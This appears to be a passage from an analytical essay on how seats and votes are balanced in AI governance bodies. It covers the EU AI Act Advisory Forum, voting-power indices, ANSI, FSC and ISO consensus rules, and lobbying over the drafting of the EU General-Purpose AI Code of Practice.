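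At the November meeting, the AI Office presented subjects it wanted advice on. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for company, or AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Because there are 179 members, much of the work will probably happen in small groups like these, which may not be balanced even if the full membership is. Members are unpaid, according to the construction research network ECTP. A company can treat the meetings as part of somebody's job, but a small charity may have to choose one group and leave the others to people with more time.

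### What 36 non-profits out of 174 can show

ECNL found that 36 of the 174 appointed members (20.7%) represent organisations registered as non-profits. It argues that only a fifth of the seats went to groups that promote rights and the public interest, although the Act requires balance between different kinds of member. ECNL has a stake in the result, but its count is useful because the Commission announced the total without a breakdown by sector.

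Whether 36 is too few depends on what one compares it with.

| What an equal share would mean | Seats out of 174 | The 36 non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five groups named in Article 67 | About 35 | Just above an equal share |
| One of three sectors: industry, academia and civil society | 58 | 22 seats short |
| Half the seats for all non-commercial interests together | 87 | 51 seats would have to come from academia and other non-commercial members |

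The first comparison is the most favourable to the Commission because it counts industry, start-ups and SMEs as three separate groups. If each of the five groups had the same number of seats, businesses would hold about 60% of the Forum. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's separate requirement of balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, so the last comparison is probably closer to the law's intended meaning, even though "balanced" need not mean exactly half.

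On that reading, ECNL's figure does not show that the Commission broke the rule, because universities and research institutes are also non-commercial and the Commission may have appointed 50 or more of them. The figure suggests that organised civil society is a fairly small part of the Forum, and that Article 67 permits this. As with the Partnership's board, the required balance is between business and everyone else, so academics can fill the places that a rights group might have expected.

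### Where to count a broadcaster, a consultant or a trade association

ECNL's argument also assumes that a registered non-profit is a public interest group. Often it is, but a trade association that exists to make its members more profitable can still be a non-profit in law, because it does not distribute profits to them. DigitalEurope represents technology companies, BDI represents German industry and ACEA represents carmakers. If all three were among the 36, the number of possible public interest groups would fall to 33, or 19%. Conversely, a university researcher who studies algorithmic discrimination may defend the public interest without belonging to a registered non-profit.

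Brejlová reports that Lukáš Benzl, head of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, said he would represent the association's members and the Czech AI ecosystem in the Forum. He wants European rules to support innovation and competitiveness as well as safety. As the only Czech member, he also hopes to pass on the experience of Czech schools, research institutes and public authorities. It would therefore be partly true to call him a non-profit representative, a business representative or a national one.

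The same problem could arise at the Partnership on AI. Its members include Software.org, a foundation linked to BSA, which lobbies for software companies. A director from such a foundation would satisfy a rule that required only a "not-for-profit organization". Somebody close to industry would then hold a seat reserved for non-profits, and the board would still count as evenly divided. The wording allows this, but that does not mean the Partnership has done it.

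Company foundations raise a similar difficulty. The Partnership on AI lists Google, DeepMind and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as separate partners. Its board treats Google and DeepMind as one interest by making them share a seat. A simple count of partners would treat them as separate interests and put Google.org on the charitable side.

Consultants are harder to assign to a sector, because their interests depend on their clients. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, 55% of JTC 21's 143 members work for companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Counting consultants as independent experts would lower the figure for industry, but someone who knew that a consultant's largest client was an AI developer would still count that consultant as industry. Neither count is reliable unless consultants disclose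 their clients, as the complainant to the European Ombudsman wanted.

The reverse case is a university laboratory that depends on company money. Because the university is academic, a rule based on legal form will count the laboratory's director as non-commercial. But if a developer pays for most of the laboratory's staff and computers, the director may hesitate to support a rule the developer opposes. Still, it would be unfair to assume that funding decides everyone's opinion, and excluding all researchers with company grants could remove many of the people who understand the most advanced systems.

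These organisations would probably be treated differently depending on the criterion used. The Partnership considers what kind of organisation a director comes from, the criterion in Article 67 is commercial interests, and ECNL counted legal registrations.

| Organisation | Partnership on AI board | Advisory Forum under Article 67 | A count of registered non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster | Public benefit side | Probably non-commercial, though less clearly if it sells advertising | Usually left out, as a public body |
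| Consultancy | Company side | Commercial | Left out |
| Trade association registered as a non-profit | Non-profit side, on a literal reading | Commercial, because it speaks for companies | Included |
| University laboratory with company funding | Public benefit side | Probably non-commercial | Depends on the university's legal form |

The Article 67 test is the best of the three for trade associations because it classifies them by the interest they represent rather than by their legal form. It is also the hardest for outsiders to apply. Anyone can look up whether an organisation is a registered non-profit, but judging its interests requires information about its members, clients and funders. A body that published those details for each organisation on it would let critics count for themselves how many seats each interest holds, and would make a vague duty of balance easier to enforce.

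### Consortia that a government convenes

Some governments invite companies, universities and non-profits to contribute to a group but lead it themselves, which avoids the problem of dividing power between sectors. The number of members from each sector then matters less, because the members do not govern the group.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in early 2024 with more than 200 member organisations. Members signed research agreements with NIST and worked on subjects such as testing methods and safety guidelines. Companies could supply engineers and test data, but this did not give them a vote on what the agency published.

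This makes it clear who is responsible for the result, but it also ties the group to the priorities of whoever is in office. In June 2025, under a new administration, the US Commerce Department renamed the institute that had housed the consortium the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". It did not need the members' agreement. The Partnership's companies could not change its purpose in the same way, because half the directors come from elsewhere.

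Britain recently chose a similar model for a narrower subject, AI assurance. Assurance means checking AI systems, for instance through tests and audits, so that buyers and the public have grounds to trust them. In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The consortium is also meant to help the economy grow through responsible use of AI. Firms that sell audits may welcome both aims, while a group representing people harmed by a faulty system might care only about assurance.

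BCS is difficult to classify because it is a registered charity with a public purpose, but many of its members work for technology companies. In a government-led consortium, this matters mainly for the quality of the advice, since ministers can overrule it. On a board with equal seats, how BCS is classified could decide which side has the majority.

The EU's Advisory Forum has features of both models. The Commission selects the members and asks the questions, much as a government does in its own consortium, but the members elect their co-chairs and adopt their own rules. The co-chairs, Lázaro Cabrera and Santos Nunes, can therefore speak for the Forum without having been appointed by the Commission, although the Commission chose everyone who could stand or vote in their election.

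## How voting rules turn seats into power

ECNL's count of the Advisory Forum's non-profits shows how many seats they hold, but not how much power those seats give them. A sector with half the seats on a board may decide nearly every vote or hardly any, depending on how many votes a motion needs and which of the other members vote together.

### Who tips the vote

In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, voters join the coalition in favour of a motion one at a time, and the voter whose votes turn it from a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that voter is pivotal. With n voters there are n! orders (1 × 2 × … × n), and the indices of all the voters add up to 1. A bloc whose members always vote the same way counts as one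 voter with several votes.

Suppose a hypothetical board has 12 seats and needs 7 votes to pass a motion. Companies hold six seats and other organisations hold six, as on the Partnership on AI's first board, but the voting rule is invented. If each half votes as a bloc, either can block a motion but neither can pass one alone. The blocs can join in only two orders, and the second to join is pivotal in both, so each has an index of 1/2.

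Now suppose the companies still vote as one, but the other half splits into academia with three seats, civil society with two and government with one. The four blocs can join in 24 orders. In 18 of these, the companies join second, third or last and are always pivotal, because the others have at most six votes without them. In the remaining six, the companies join first, and the next sector to join is pivotal because it supplies the seventh vote. The companies' index is therefore 18/24, or 3/4, and each of the other sectors has 2/24, or 1/12. Academia has three times as many seats as government but no more power, since the companies need only one extra vote and can get it from any other sector.

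The result reverses if the non-company half votes as a bloc and the six companies vote separately. There are then seven voters, and the bloc is pivotal unless it joins first, so its index is 6/7. The six companies share the remaining 1/7.

Power depends on the voting threshold as well as on the blocs. In the table, the 12 seats stay the same while the voting rule or the way members vote changes.

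| How the board votes | Companies (6 seats) | Academia (3) | Civil society (2) | Government (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 members separately, 7 votes needed | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Each sector as a bloc, 7 votes needed | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Each sector as a bloc, 8 votes needed | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Each sector as a bloc, all four must agree | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Power matches seats only in the first row, which adds up the indices of each sector's individual members. In the third row, the government member can attend, speak and vote, but their vote never changes the result, because no combination of the other sectors has exactly seven votes.

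Equal seats give the two sides equal power only when both are equally united. If all the non-company members vote for a motion and one company joins them, such as a bank that only buys AI, the motion passes even if the other five companies object.

A chair can also give one side more power when seats are split equally. If each side votes as a bloc and the chair has a casting vote to break ties, the side that holds the chair wins every contested vote. Its power index rises from 1/2 to 1, though it gains no seats.

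### What the index leaves out

The index treats every joining order as equally likely, but in practice some coalitions are far more likely than others. If the academics on the 12-seat board usually side with the companies, those two sectors together have nine votes, and civil society and government almost never decide anything, whatever their index. If the academics usually agree with civil society instead, the government member will often be the only one willing to deal with the companies, and that single seat will hold much more than 1/12 of the power.

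The Banzhaf index gives somewhat different numbers because it counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given voter and ignores the order in which members join. For the board in the second row, it gives companies 7/10 and each of the other sectors 1/10.

Neither index measures persuasion or the advantage of knowing how the AI models work. Both are most useful when designing a body, before anyone can know who will agree with whom. Once a body exists, its past votes are better evidence, if it publishes them.

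### How many votes it takes to block

A group that cannot pass a motion may still be able to block one. The smallest number of votes that can block a motion is called a blocking minority.

The 36 registered non-profits on the Advisory Forum can block a motion by themselves only if it needs votes from at least 139 of the 174 appointed members, or about 80%. Few bodies require such a large majority. Under a two-thirds rule, a motion would need 116 votes, so the non-profits would need 23 allies to reach the 59 votes required to block it. Under a simple majority rule, they would need 51 allies.

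These figures assume that everybody votes. Many bodies count only the votes cast, which favors whoever turns up. If the Forum required two-thirds of the votes cast, the 36 could block a motion on their own whenever fewer than 108 members voted. But they would lose influence if the unpaid work kept half of them away while the companies sent everyone.

### A one-third cap on any interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American national standards, and its rules limit the share of votes that any one interest can hold. Under the traditional test of balance in those rules (ANSI, 2025), no interest category may make up more than one-third of the committee voting on a safety standard. For other standards, no category may have a majority.

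ANSI leaves each organisation to define consensus in its own procedures. In the example ANSI gives, more than half of the committee must vote, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting, not counting abstentions, must approve.

Together, the cap and the two-thirds rule can prevent a single interest from blocking a standard. On a committee of 12, an interest at the cap has four votes. If everyone votes, the other eight are exactly the two-thirds needed to pass the standard, though a fifth opponent would be enough to block it. Where three interests have four votes each, any two can outvote the third. But if two members from the other interests abstain, seven of the remaining ten votes must be in favour, so an interest with four votes can block the standard.

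Outside safety standards, one interest may hold half the seats. Under the two-thirds rule, it cannot pass anything alone, but it can block everything. How much power one interest can hold over an AI standard could therefore depend on whether the committee regards its subject as safety. A standard for testing whether a medical model gives dangerous advice clearly qualifies, while one for documenting training data might not.

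The cap is also flexible. ANSI now describes it as the historical criterion, and its Executive Standards Council can approve a different formula. If a committee is out of balance, the organisation must reach out to the missing interests, but it can continue work in the meantime. Nobody has to check whether one interest dominates the process unless an affected party complains in writing. In a February notice, ANSI (2026) asked the organisations to confirm that they comply with the 2025 edition, which remains in force.

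ANSI has stricter rules for sorting members. Organisations must at least consider separate categories for producers, users and the general interest, and they may not create categories to evade the balance requirement. Without that ban, AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers could count as three separate categories, each take a third of the seats, and fill the committee. Organisations normally classify members, including consultants, by the interests of the employer or sponsor they represent, and members must disclose relevant funding.

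A single consumer group on such a committee cannot stop a standard, but it can require a response to its objections. The organisation must try to resolve every objection that comes with a comment on the text, and report any it cannot resolve to the whole committee. Members may then change their votes, and the objector may appeal on procedural grounds.

### Three chambers that must all agree

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose label appears on wood and paper products, instead gives each interest a veto through chamber voting, in which each group votes separately and a motion needs the support of all of them. FSC sorts its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the voting weight. Within each chamber, members from the global North hold half the vote and members from the global South hold the other half. In each half, individuals have 10% of the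 vote and organisations have 90%. A company that signed up hundreds of friendly individuals in one half of a chamber could therefore gain at most a sixtieth of the total vote through them.

Under the FSC (2025) rules of procedure, to pass, a motion needs two-thirds of the votes overall and a simple majority in every chamber. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must also take part. Abstentions count towards that quorum but not towards the result.

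A motion passes if it wins a majority in each chamber (companies, environmental groups and social groups) and two-thirds of the vote overall. Opponents can block it with half the votes cast in a single chamber, which is one-sixth of the total weight if every chamber votes in full. If they are scattered across the chambers, they need more than a third of the total vote. Members of one chamber could also deny the motion a quorum by not voting, although the organisers may extend the voting period.

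The 2022 assembly in Bali shows how much this can matter. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* gives the results of several votes, chosen by Earthsight, a campaign group that has long criticised the FSC, because it cared about those motions. One of them, Motion 30, would have required the FSC to track volumes of wood through its whole system, which makes it harder to pass off uncertified wood as certified. The motion failed because it won only 46% of the vote in the economic chamber, despite winning 74% overall and 90% in the environmental chamber. It would have passed with a swing of just over four points among the companies, or between 1% and 2% of the total vote.

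Another motion would have stopped firms from advertising an FSC certificate if they handled no FSC-certified wood. It won 69% overall but failed because 74% of the economic chamber opposed it. A third motion, on the FSC's management culture, won only 52% overall, so it would have failed under the two-thirds rule even without the chambers, though Earthsight counts its defeat as another industry veto.

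The rule benefited campaign groups as well as companies. In Bali, 73% of the economic chamber supported a proposal that, according to Earthsight, would have let the FSC expel members for denigrating it, but the social and environmental chambers rejected the proposal. Several campaign groups had criticised the FSC in an open letter the year before. Without chambers, their protection from expulsion would have depended on the overall vote.

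Where each chamber has a veto, it matters a great deal which groups get a chamber. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a proposal for a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples, among the motions at the October 2025 assembly in Panama. It would have given Indigenous members a veto and made every other motion harder to pass. The FSC did not name it among the motions that passed. Members did approve a motion on criteria for assigning new members to the three existing chambers (FSC, 2025).

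### Consensus among countries

The FSC defines consensus as "the absence of sustained opposition", and treats a motion that meets its voting thresholds as having achieved it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, use similar words with a different effect. Their long-standing definition of consensus is general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition to substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. An earlier edition of the ISO/IEC directives adds that consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections".

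That definition could give a small group considerable power if the committee regards the group as important and its objection as substantial. In practice, the committee's leadership usually makes both judgements, so a consumer association with a serious objection might hold up a draft in one committee but not in another.

Countries later cast formal votes through their national standards bodies. According to a February bulletin from ISO (2026), a draft international standard and its final draft each need approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. If 40 countries vote, 30 can pass the standard and 11 can block it. No sector has its own vote, so a company or a rights group has to persuade its national body. A multinational company with offices in 11 countries can try to persuade 11 national bodies.

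ISO and the IEC brought a single new rulebook into force on 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) listed the 20 most significant changes in a letter that May, and they did not include a new approval threshold. However, every project must now reach approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an international standard, or ISO cancels it automatically. This change makes persistent opposition more powerful, because opponents who cannot gather a quarter of the votes may still block a project by prolonging the argument until time runs out.

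The FSC and ISO define consensus in almost the same way but give civil society very different amounts of power. At the FSC, half of the environmental chamber can stop a motion even if every company supports it. At ISO, environmental groups can object but cannot vote.

### A veto over high-risk AI

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a system for governing language models in which the public's role grows with the risk. Low-risk uses would need only public comments and hearings. Medium-risk uses would go to citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, groups such as civil society, industry and affected communities would share formal authority over decisions, "including veto rights". The paper focuses mainly on threats to democracy, and its examples include automated political advertising and chatbots aimed at voters.

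If each of the seven groups had a full veto, each would have a power index of 1/7, and nothing could pass without all of them. Civil society would be as powerful as industry, however few seats it held. An academic panel that never reached agreement could also block every decision.

The proposed "veto" is closer to a right of appeal. An affected community that objects can petition for an independent review, which forces a safety committee to reconsider. The company that wants to use the system must then show that it has reduced the risk, but the committee still decides. It could demand changes to a system whose risk score is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suspend one above 0.8. The strength of the veto would depend on who sits on the committee and how they vote, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia do not set a voting rule.

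The paper gives affected communities more power when groups cannot agree on how to weigh the risks. In that case, the most protective assessment from the communities directly affected prevails, so one community could push a system's score over the threshold at which the committee may act. The paper acknowledges that it has no clear method for deciding who legitimately speaks for a community, which is a serious gap when that person's assessment can override everyone else's.

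The usual objection to vetoes is that they protect the status quo. Anyone content with present arrangements can refuse to agree, while people who want change must win over every group. Sahoo and Chhawacharia list this among their own open problems, writing that seeking consensus "may entrench the status quo and block structural reforms".

How far the objection applies depends on what happens when the groups can't agree. If a company needs approval before it releases a chatbot that targets voters, a rights group can keep the chatbot off the market by vetoing the approval, while an industry veto is of little use because industry is the applicant. If such chatbots are already legal and the committee wants to restrict them, an industry veto keeps them on the market and the rights group's veto achieves nothing. Since companies have already released many AI systems, giving every group a veto over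 new restrictions would mostly help the companies.

The FSC's wood-tracking motion fits this pattern. The existing rules suited enough of the companies, which could keep them by voting no. But three years later, in 2025, a related motion for a roadmap towards a digital system for controlling volumes passed all three chambers. A roadmap is a weaker commitment than the "implementation" in the earlier motion's title, as recorded in FSC's *Motions Outcome*.

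One answer is to let a group veto the release of a system but not safeguards. Another is to put a time limit on the veto, so that the group can force a delay and a second look but cannot refuse forever. The right to reconsideration in *The Last Vote* is roughly this second kind. Under either rule, though, a rights group could also hold back a system that most of the people affected would have welcomed. *The Last Vote* describes plans to test its scoring method on past cases and then start with small municipal trials, but it does not yet show how such a veto works in practice.

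### When the vote is only advice

These calculations matter less in a body that only advises. The European Commission can adopt guidelines on the AI Act with or without the Advisory Forum's support. If we count the Commission as a voter on those guidelines alongside the Forum's members, its index is 1 and each member's is 0.

Advice can still change the Commission's mind, but no vote total guarantees that it will. If an opinion passes by 90 votes to 84, the Commission can see that the Forum is divided and choose the side it prefers. A short technical point that developers and rights groups both support is harder to dismiss. If the Forum publishes minority views, the losing side may influence the Commission almost as much as the winning side, since the Commission reads the arguments of both.

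Blocking is also less useful because the Commission could proceed without an opinion if the non-profits stopped one they disliked. A group that wants stricter rules would usually do better to let the opinion pass and attach its objections.

The Forum makes some binding decisions about itself, such as electing its co-chairs, and in those decisions the voting rule affects who has power. If all members vote for both posts, commercial members can help choose the co-chair who represents the non-commercial side. The ILO prevents this kind of influence by holding separate elections for employers and workers. A member with one vote among more than 170 probably has less influence over the text of an opinion than the person who writes the first draft and decides which comments to include.

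## Independent chairs and the drafting of the EU Code of Practice

Whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence, so an organiser may prefer to give that job to people who represent no sector. The European Commission's AI Office did this for the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs instead of dividing the positions between companies, universities and campaign groups. The experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 participants could comment on the text but did not vote on it.

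When participants don't vote on a text, their influence depends largely on access to the experts drafting it. Companies that develop AI models had separate workshops with these experts from the start, while other participants relied mainly on large online meetings and written comments. The companies could also refuse to sign the finished code.

### Thirteen experts, three drafts and a final text

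The AI Office called for participants and chairs in July 2024. According to the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs were to synthesise submissions from participants and a public consultation. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists five chairs and eight vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, "including absence of financial interests", and sought a mix of genders and countries. The criterion on financial interests is stricter than the disclosure rule for the UN's scientific panel.

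The chairs led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means and how companies should manage them internally. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so only the developers of those models have to address it.

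The experts were not independent of the Commission, even though company money was kept out. The AI Office selected them, organised the process and gave them legal advice. It also added its own text box to the second draft, warning that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every developer, including those that do not sign the code. It wrote that the list of risks might therefore ultimately belong in its own guidelines rather than in the code.

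Work began on 30 September 2024, and the experts published a first draft on 14 November. They received 354 written submissions on it, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and published the second draft on 19 December, five weeks after the first. They acknowledged that they had been short of time and that some passages might be unchanged because they had not got to them yet. The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, about three weeks late. The AI Act called for a finished code by 2 May, but the Commission published the final version on 10 July, less than a month before the developers' legal duties took effect.

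### Who could reach the drafters

The July 2024 call promised developers their own workshops because they are the code's "main addressees". This fits their larger role under Article 56 of the AI Act. The first workshop took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft appeared, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl published in April 2025, gives the most detailed account of the channels open to each sector. The investigation draws on confidential lobby papers and interviews with participants, some of them anonymous. It found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of a list of organisations invited to the developers' workshops, so the list had a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had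 approved as participants.

The other 350 or so organisations met the chairs in online working groups. They had to send in questions beforehand through a polling platform, where other participants could vote for them. The AI Office usually took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, but they could react with emojis.

The Commission describes the same meetings more favourably, saying that participants could give spoken feedback. Both accounts may be right, because participants could apply for a speaking slot. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI presented its views in the working groups several times, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). But Corporate Europe Observatory found that the deadline to apply sometimes passed before participants had received the document they wanted to speak about.

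Choosing questions by popularity also favours groups that can coordinate. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. A trade association that already knows its members can organise votes for a question much more easily.

Everyone could comment in writing. The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked participants to rate the draft from 1 to 5, allowed up to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) for overall comments, and included separate questions on each section. Participants had 27 days, over Christmas and New Year, to respond to the second draft and 19 days to respond to the third. A large company could divide the sections among its staff, but many civil society groups had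 only one or two people following the whole process. External consultants then helped review or summarise the responses, and Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported a complaint to the European Ombudsman about their business ties.

Civil society groups got their own workshop on 24 March 2025, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*, a submission from the European consumer organisation BEUC. By then the experts had published all three drafts, and comments on the third were due six days later. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 told the investigators that the organisers had said only minor changes were still possible.

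| Channel | Model developers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments on each draft | Yes | Yes |
| Working group meetings | Yes | Yes |
| Separate workshops with the chairs | Four scheduled between October 2024 and March 2025 | One, after the third draft |

The AI Office promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants and repeated the promise in December, but people involved told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre brief, also reports complaints from experts in the working groups that the Commission became much less open around the time of the third draft. In June 2025, the Tech Policy Press commentary *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive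 access to the latest text.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the AI Office included civil society, though the AI Act did not require it to, but gave developers direct access to the chairs. This is a fair defence of holding workshops for developers, but it does not explain why civil society had to wait until the last round for one, or why the minutes went missing.

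### Discrimination in the drafts and the final text

The list of systemic risks was one of the most disputed parts of the code. Signatories must assess each risk on the mandatory list for every model the safety chapter covers, and decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Large-scale illegal discrimination was originally on the mandatory list but was later removed.

According to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*, the first draft listed six types of systemic risk, including cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, and large-scale manipulation. The law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories had to base their risk assessment on this list.

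The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), whose European branch later provided a co-chair of the Advisory Forum, wanted a broader entry on discrimination. It asked the chairs to drop "large-scale" because the term might lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also objected to "illegal" because it is unclear how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

The second draft of the Code named five "selected" risks that signatories had to treat as systemic. One was discrimination, for example by models widely used in high-stakes automated decisions. A separate list of "additional risks for consideration" covered privacy, child sexual abuse material and other threats to fundamental rights. Discrimination was on the mandatory list, although Torchio and Goodger write that this draft made large-scale discrimination optional.

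The third draft downgraded discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a company had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Rights groups and children's charities protested to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in an open letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They objected that the draft treated child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent the same way.

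The final text partly reversed the change. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, they compile a list of possibilities, study each one and decide which are systemic. Non-discrimination is among the examples they must draw on for that list.

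| Version | Status of discrimination | What a signatory had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six types of systemic risk | Base its risk assessment on the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five selected systemic risks | Treat it as systemic |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On the optional list | Examine it if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities |
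| Final code, July 2025 | An example of a possible systemic risk | Consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

Suppose a developer's new model ranks job applicants from one minority lower than equally qualified applicants from other groups, and thousands of employers use it. Under the second draft, the developer would have had to treat this as a systemic risk and define a level at which it became unacceptable. Under the final code, the developer has to consider the problem. But if it concludes that older and weaker models discriminate just as much, the risk would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and the developer could leave it out of the rest of the assessment.

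Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because it no longer ranks systemic risks. It does drop the separate optional list, but the four specified risks still have a special status. Companies cannot decide that these four are irrelevant, and must define measurable tiers for each based on what the model can do. For other risks, they may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable.

### Did the companies cause the change?

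Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that discrimination should become an optional risk, according to lobby papers seen by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft then made this change, and the group concluded that the companies "got their way".

The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but it does little to explain why the chairs agreed. The companies had sent these papers to EU member states, not to the chairs. National governments could have passed the argument on, since the chairs met their representatives in January 2025, but the investigation does not trace whether they did.

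The chairs also had a legal reason for the change. In the second draft, they listed the considerations they used to select risks, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a model's developer could assess it. Discrimination does not fit either consideration well, because simple models can discriminate too and much depends on how a customer uses the model. The experts responsible for the safety chapter called specificity to high-impact capabilities the core of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk in a July 2025 statement, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

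But the law did not force the chairs to downgrade discrimination. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that Recital 110 of the Act names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models, and it attributes the third draft to an overly narrow reading of the definition. The chairs could have defended either version, and lobbying is most likely to make a difference in such cases.

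The politics around the code had also changed. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes the code's political situation as difficult because the Commission now wanted to simplify rules and make Europe a leader in AI. The US government's letter against the code became public only in late April, so it is unlikely to explain the draft published on 11 March, but it may have affected the final text.

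The match is closer on copyright. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry paper on the second draft, published in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended limiting companies' duty to check their training data to "reasonable efforts". The third draft replaced the duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. The chairs adopted both the weaker duty and the phrase. But "reasonable efforts" is a common legal phrase, and the chairs may have chosen it without seeing the paper.

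Companies did not get everything they asked for. The same paper opposed compulsory third-party risk assessments, but the final code requires signatories to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

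Civil society groups also had mixed results. The final code dropped the second draft's commitment on protecting whistleblowers. However, non-discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images returned as examples that companies must consider, after the groups had protested about these risks. If the March change is taken as proof of Google's influence, the same reasoning would make the July change proof of civil society's influence.

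The companies probably did influence the third draft, given their better access and the number of simultaneous changes in their favour. The evidence for this is stronger on copyright than on discrimination, where the chairs had their own reason for the change. Minutes of the workshops and a record of which arguments persuaded the chairs would be much better evidence than similarities between texts. Without them, critics cannot prove that the companies dictated a change, and the chairs would struggle to show that they decided independently.

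### Outnumbered, and chaired by academics

Google complained to the Commission in a January 2025 meeting that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true by headcount. The organisations invited to the developers' workshops made up about 8% of participants (a little over 30 of nearly 400), although they would have to carry out most of what the code required.

Headcount matters most when people vote, and participants voted only on which questions the chairs should answer. The developers were at a disadvantage in those votes, and a popular question about copyright or fundamental rights could push a technical one out of the top ten. The developers could then raise the technical question at their own workshop, but a writers' association whose question failed had no second chance until the last round, if it had one at all.

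The developers also disagreed among themselves, and not all of them opposed strict rules. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, was on the list for the developers' workshops. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comment on the third draft, the company criticised the choice of systemic risks and the weaker transparency requirements, which it considered a problem for smaller organisations.

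Industry also objected to who led the working groups. The industry paper on the second draft described them as "led by members of civil society". This is wrong, since the chairs served as individual experts, and Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* describes them as academics and researchers. The safety experts themselves mentioned experience in industry and policymaking as well as academia.

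Still, the complaint about academic chairs reflects a reasonable worry. A researcher who has never had to release a model may underestimate what a test costs, or require a report that takes engineers away from more useful safety work. Screening for financial interests makes this more likely because it excludes people whom the developers currently employ. The chairs therefore needed to learn from those people, and the workshops let them do so. This need is the best argument for the privileged access that campaigners criticise.

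The chairs could have held early workshops for civil society and still drawn on companies' technical knowledge. In the same week, they could have asked companies what was technically feasible and rights groups which harms they were seeing, then published both sets of minutes before the next draft.

Even with equal workshops, companies would have had one advantage, because the code is voluntary and needed their signatures. Meta's chief lobbyist said early on that the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters had to give them enough to make them sign. Reporters Without Borders walked out, and other campaign groups could have done the same, but the code did not need their signatures.

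### Who signed, and who is involved now

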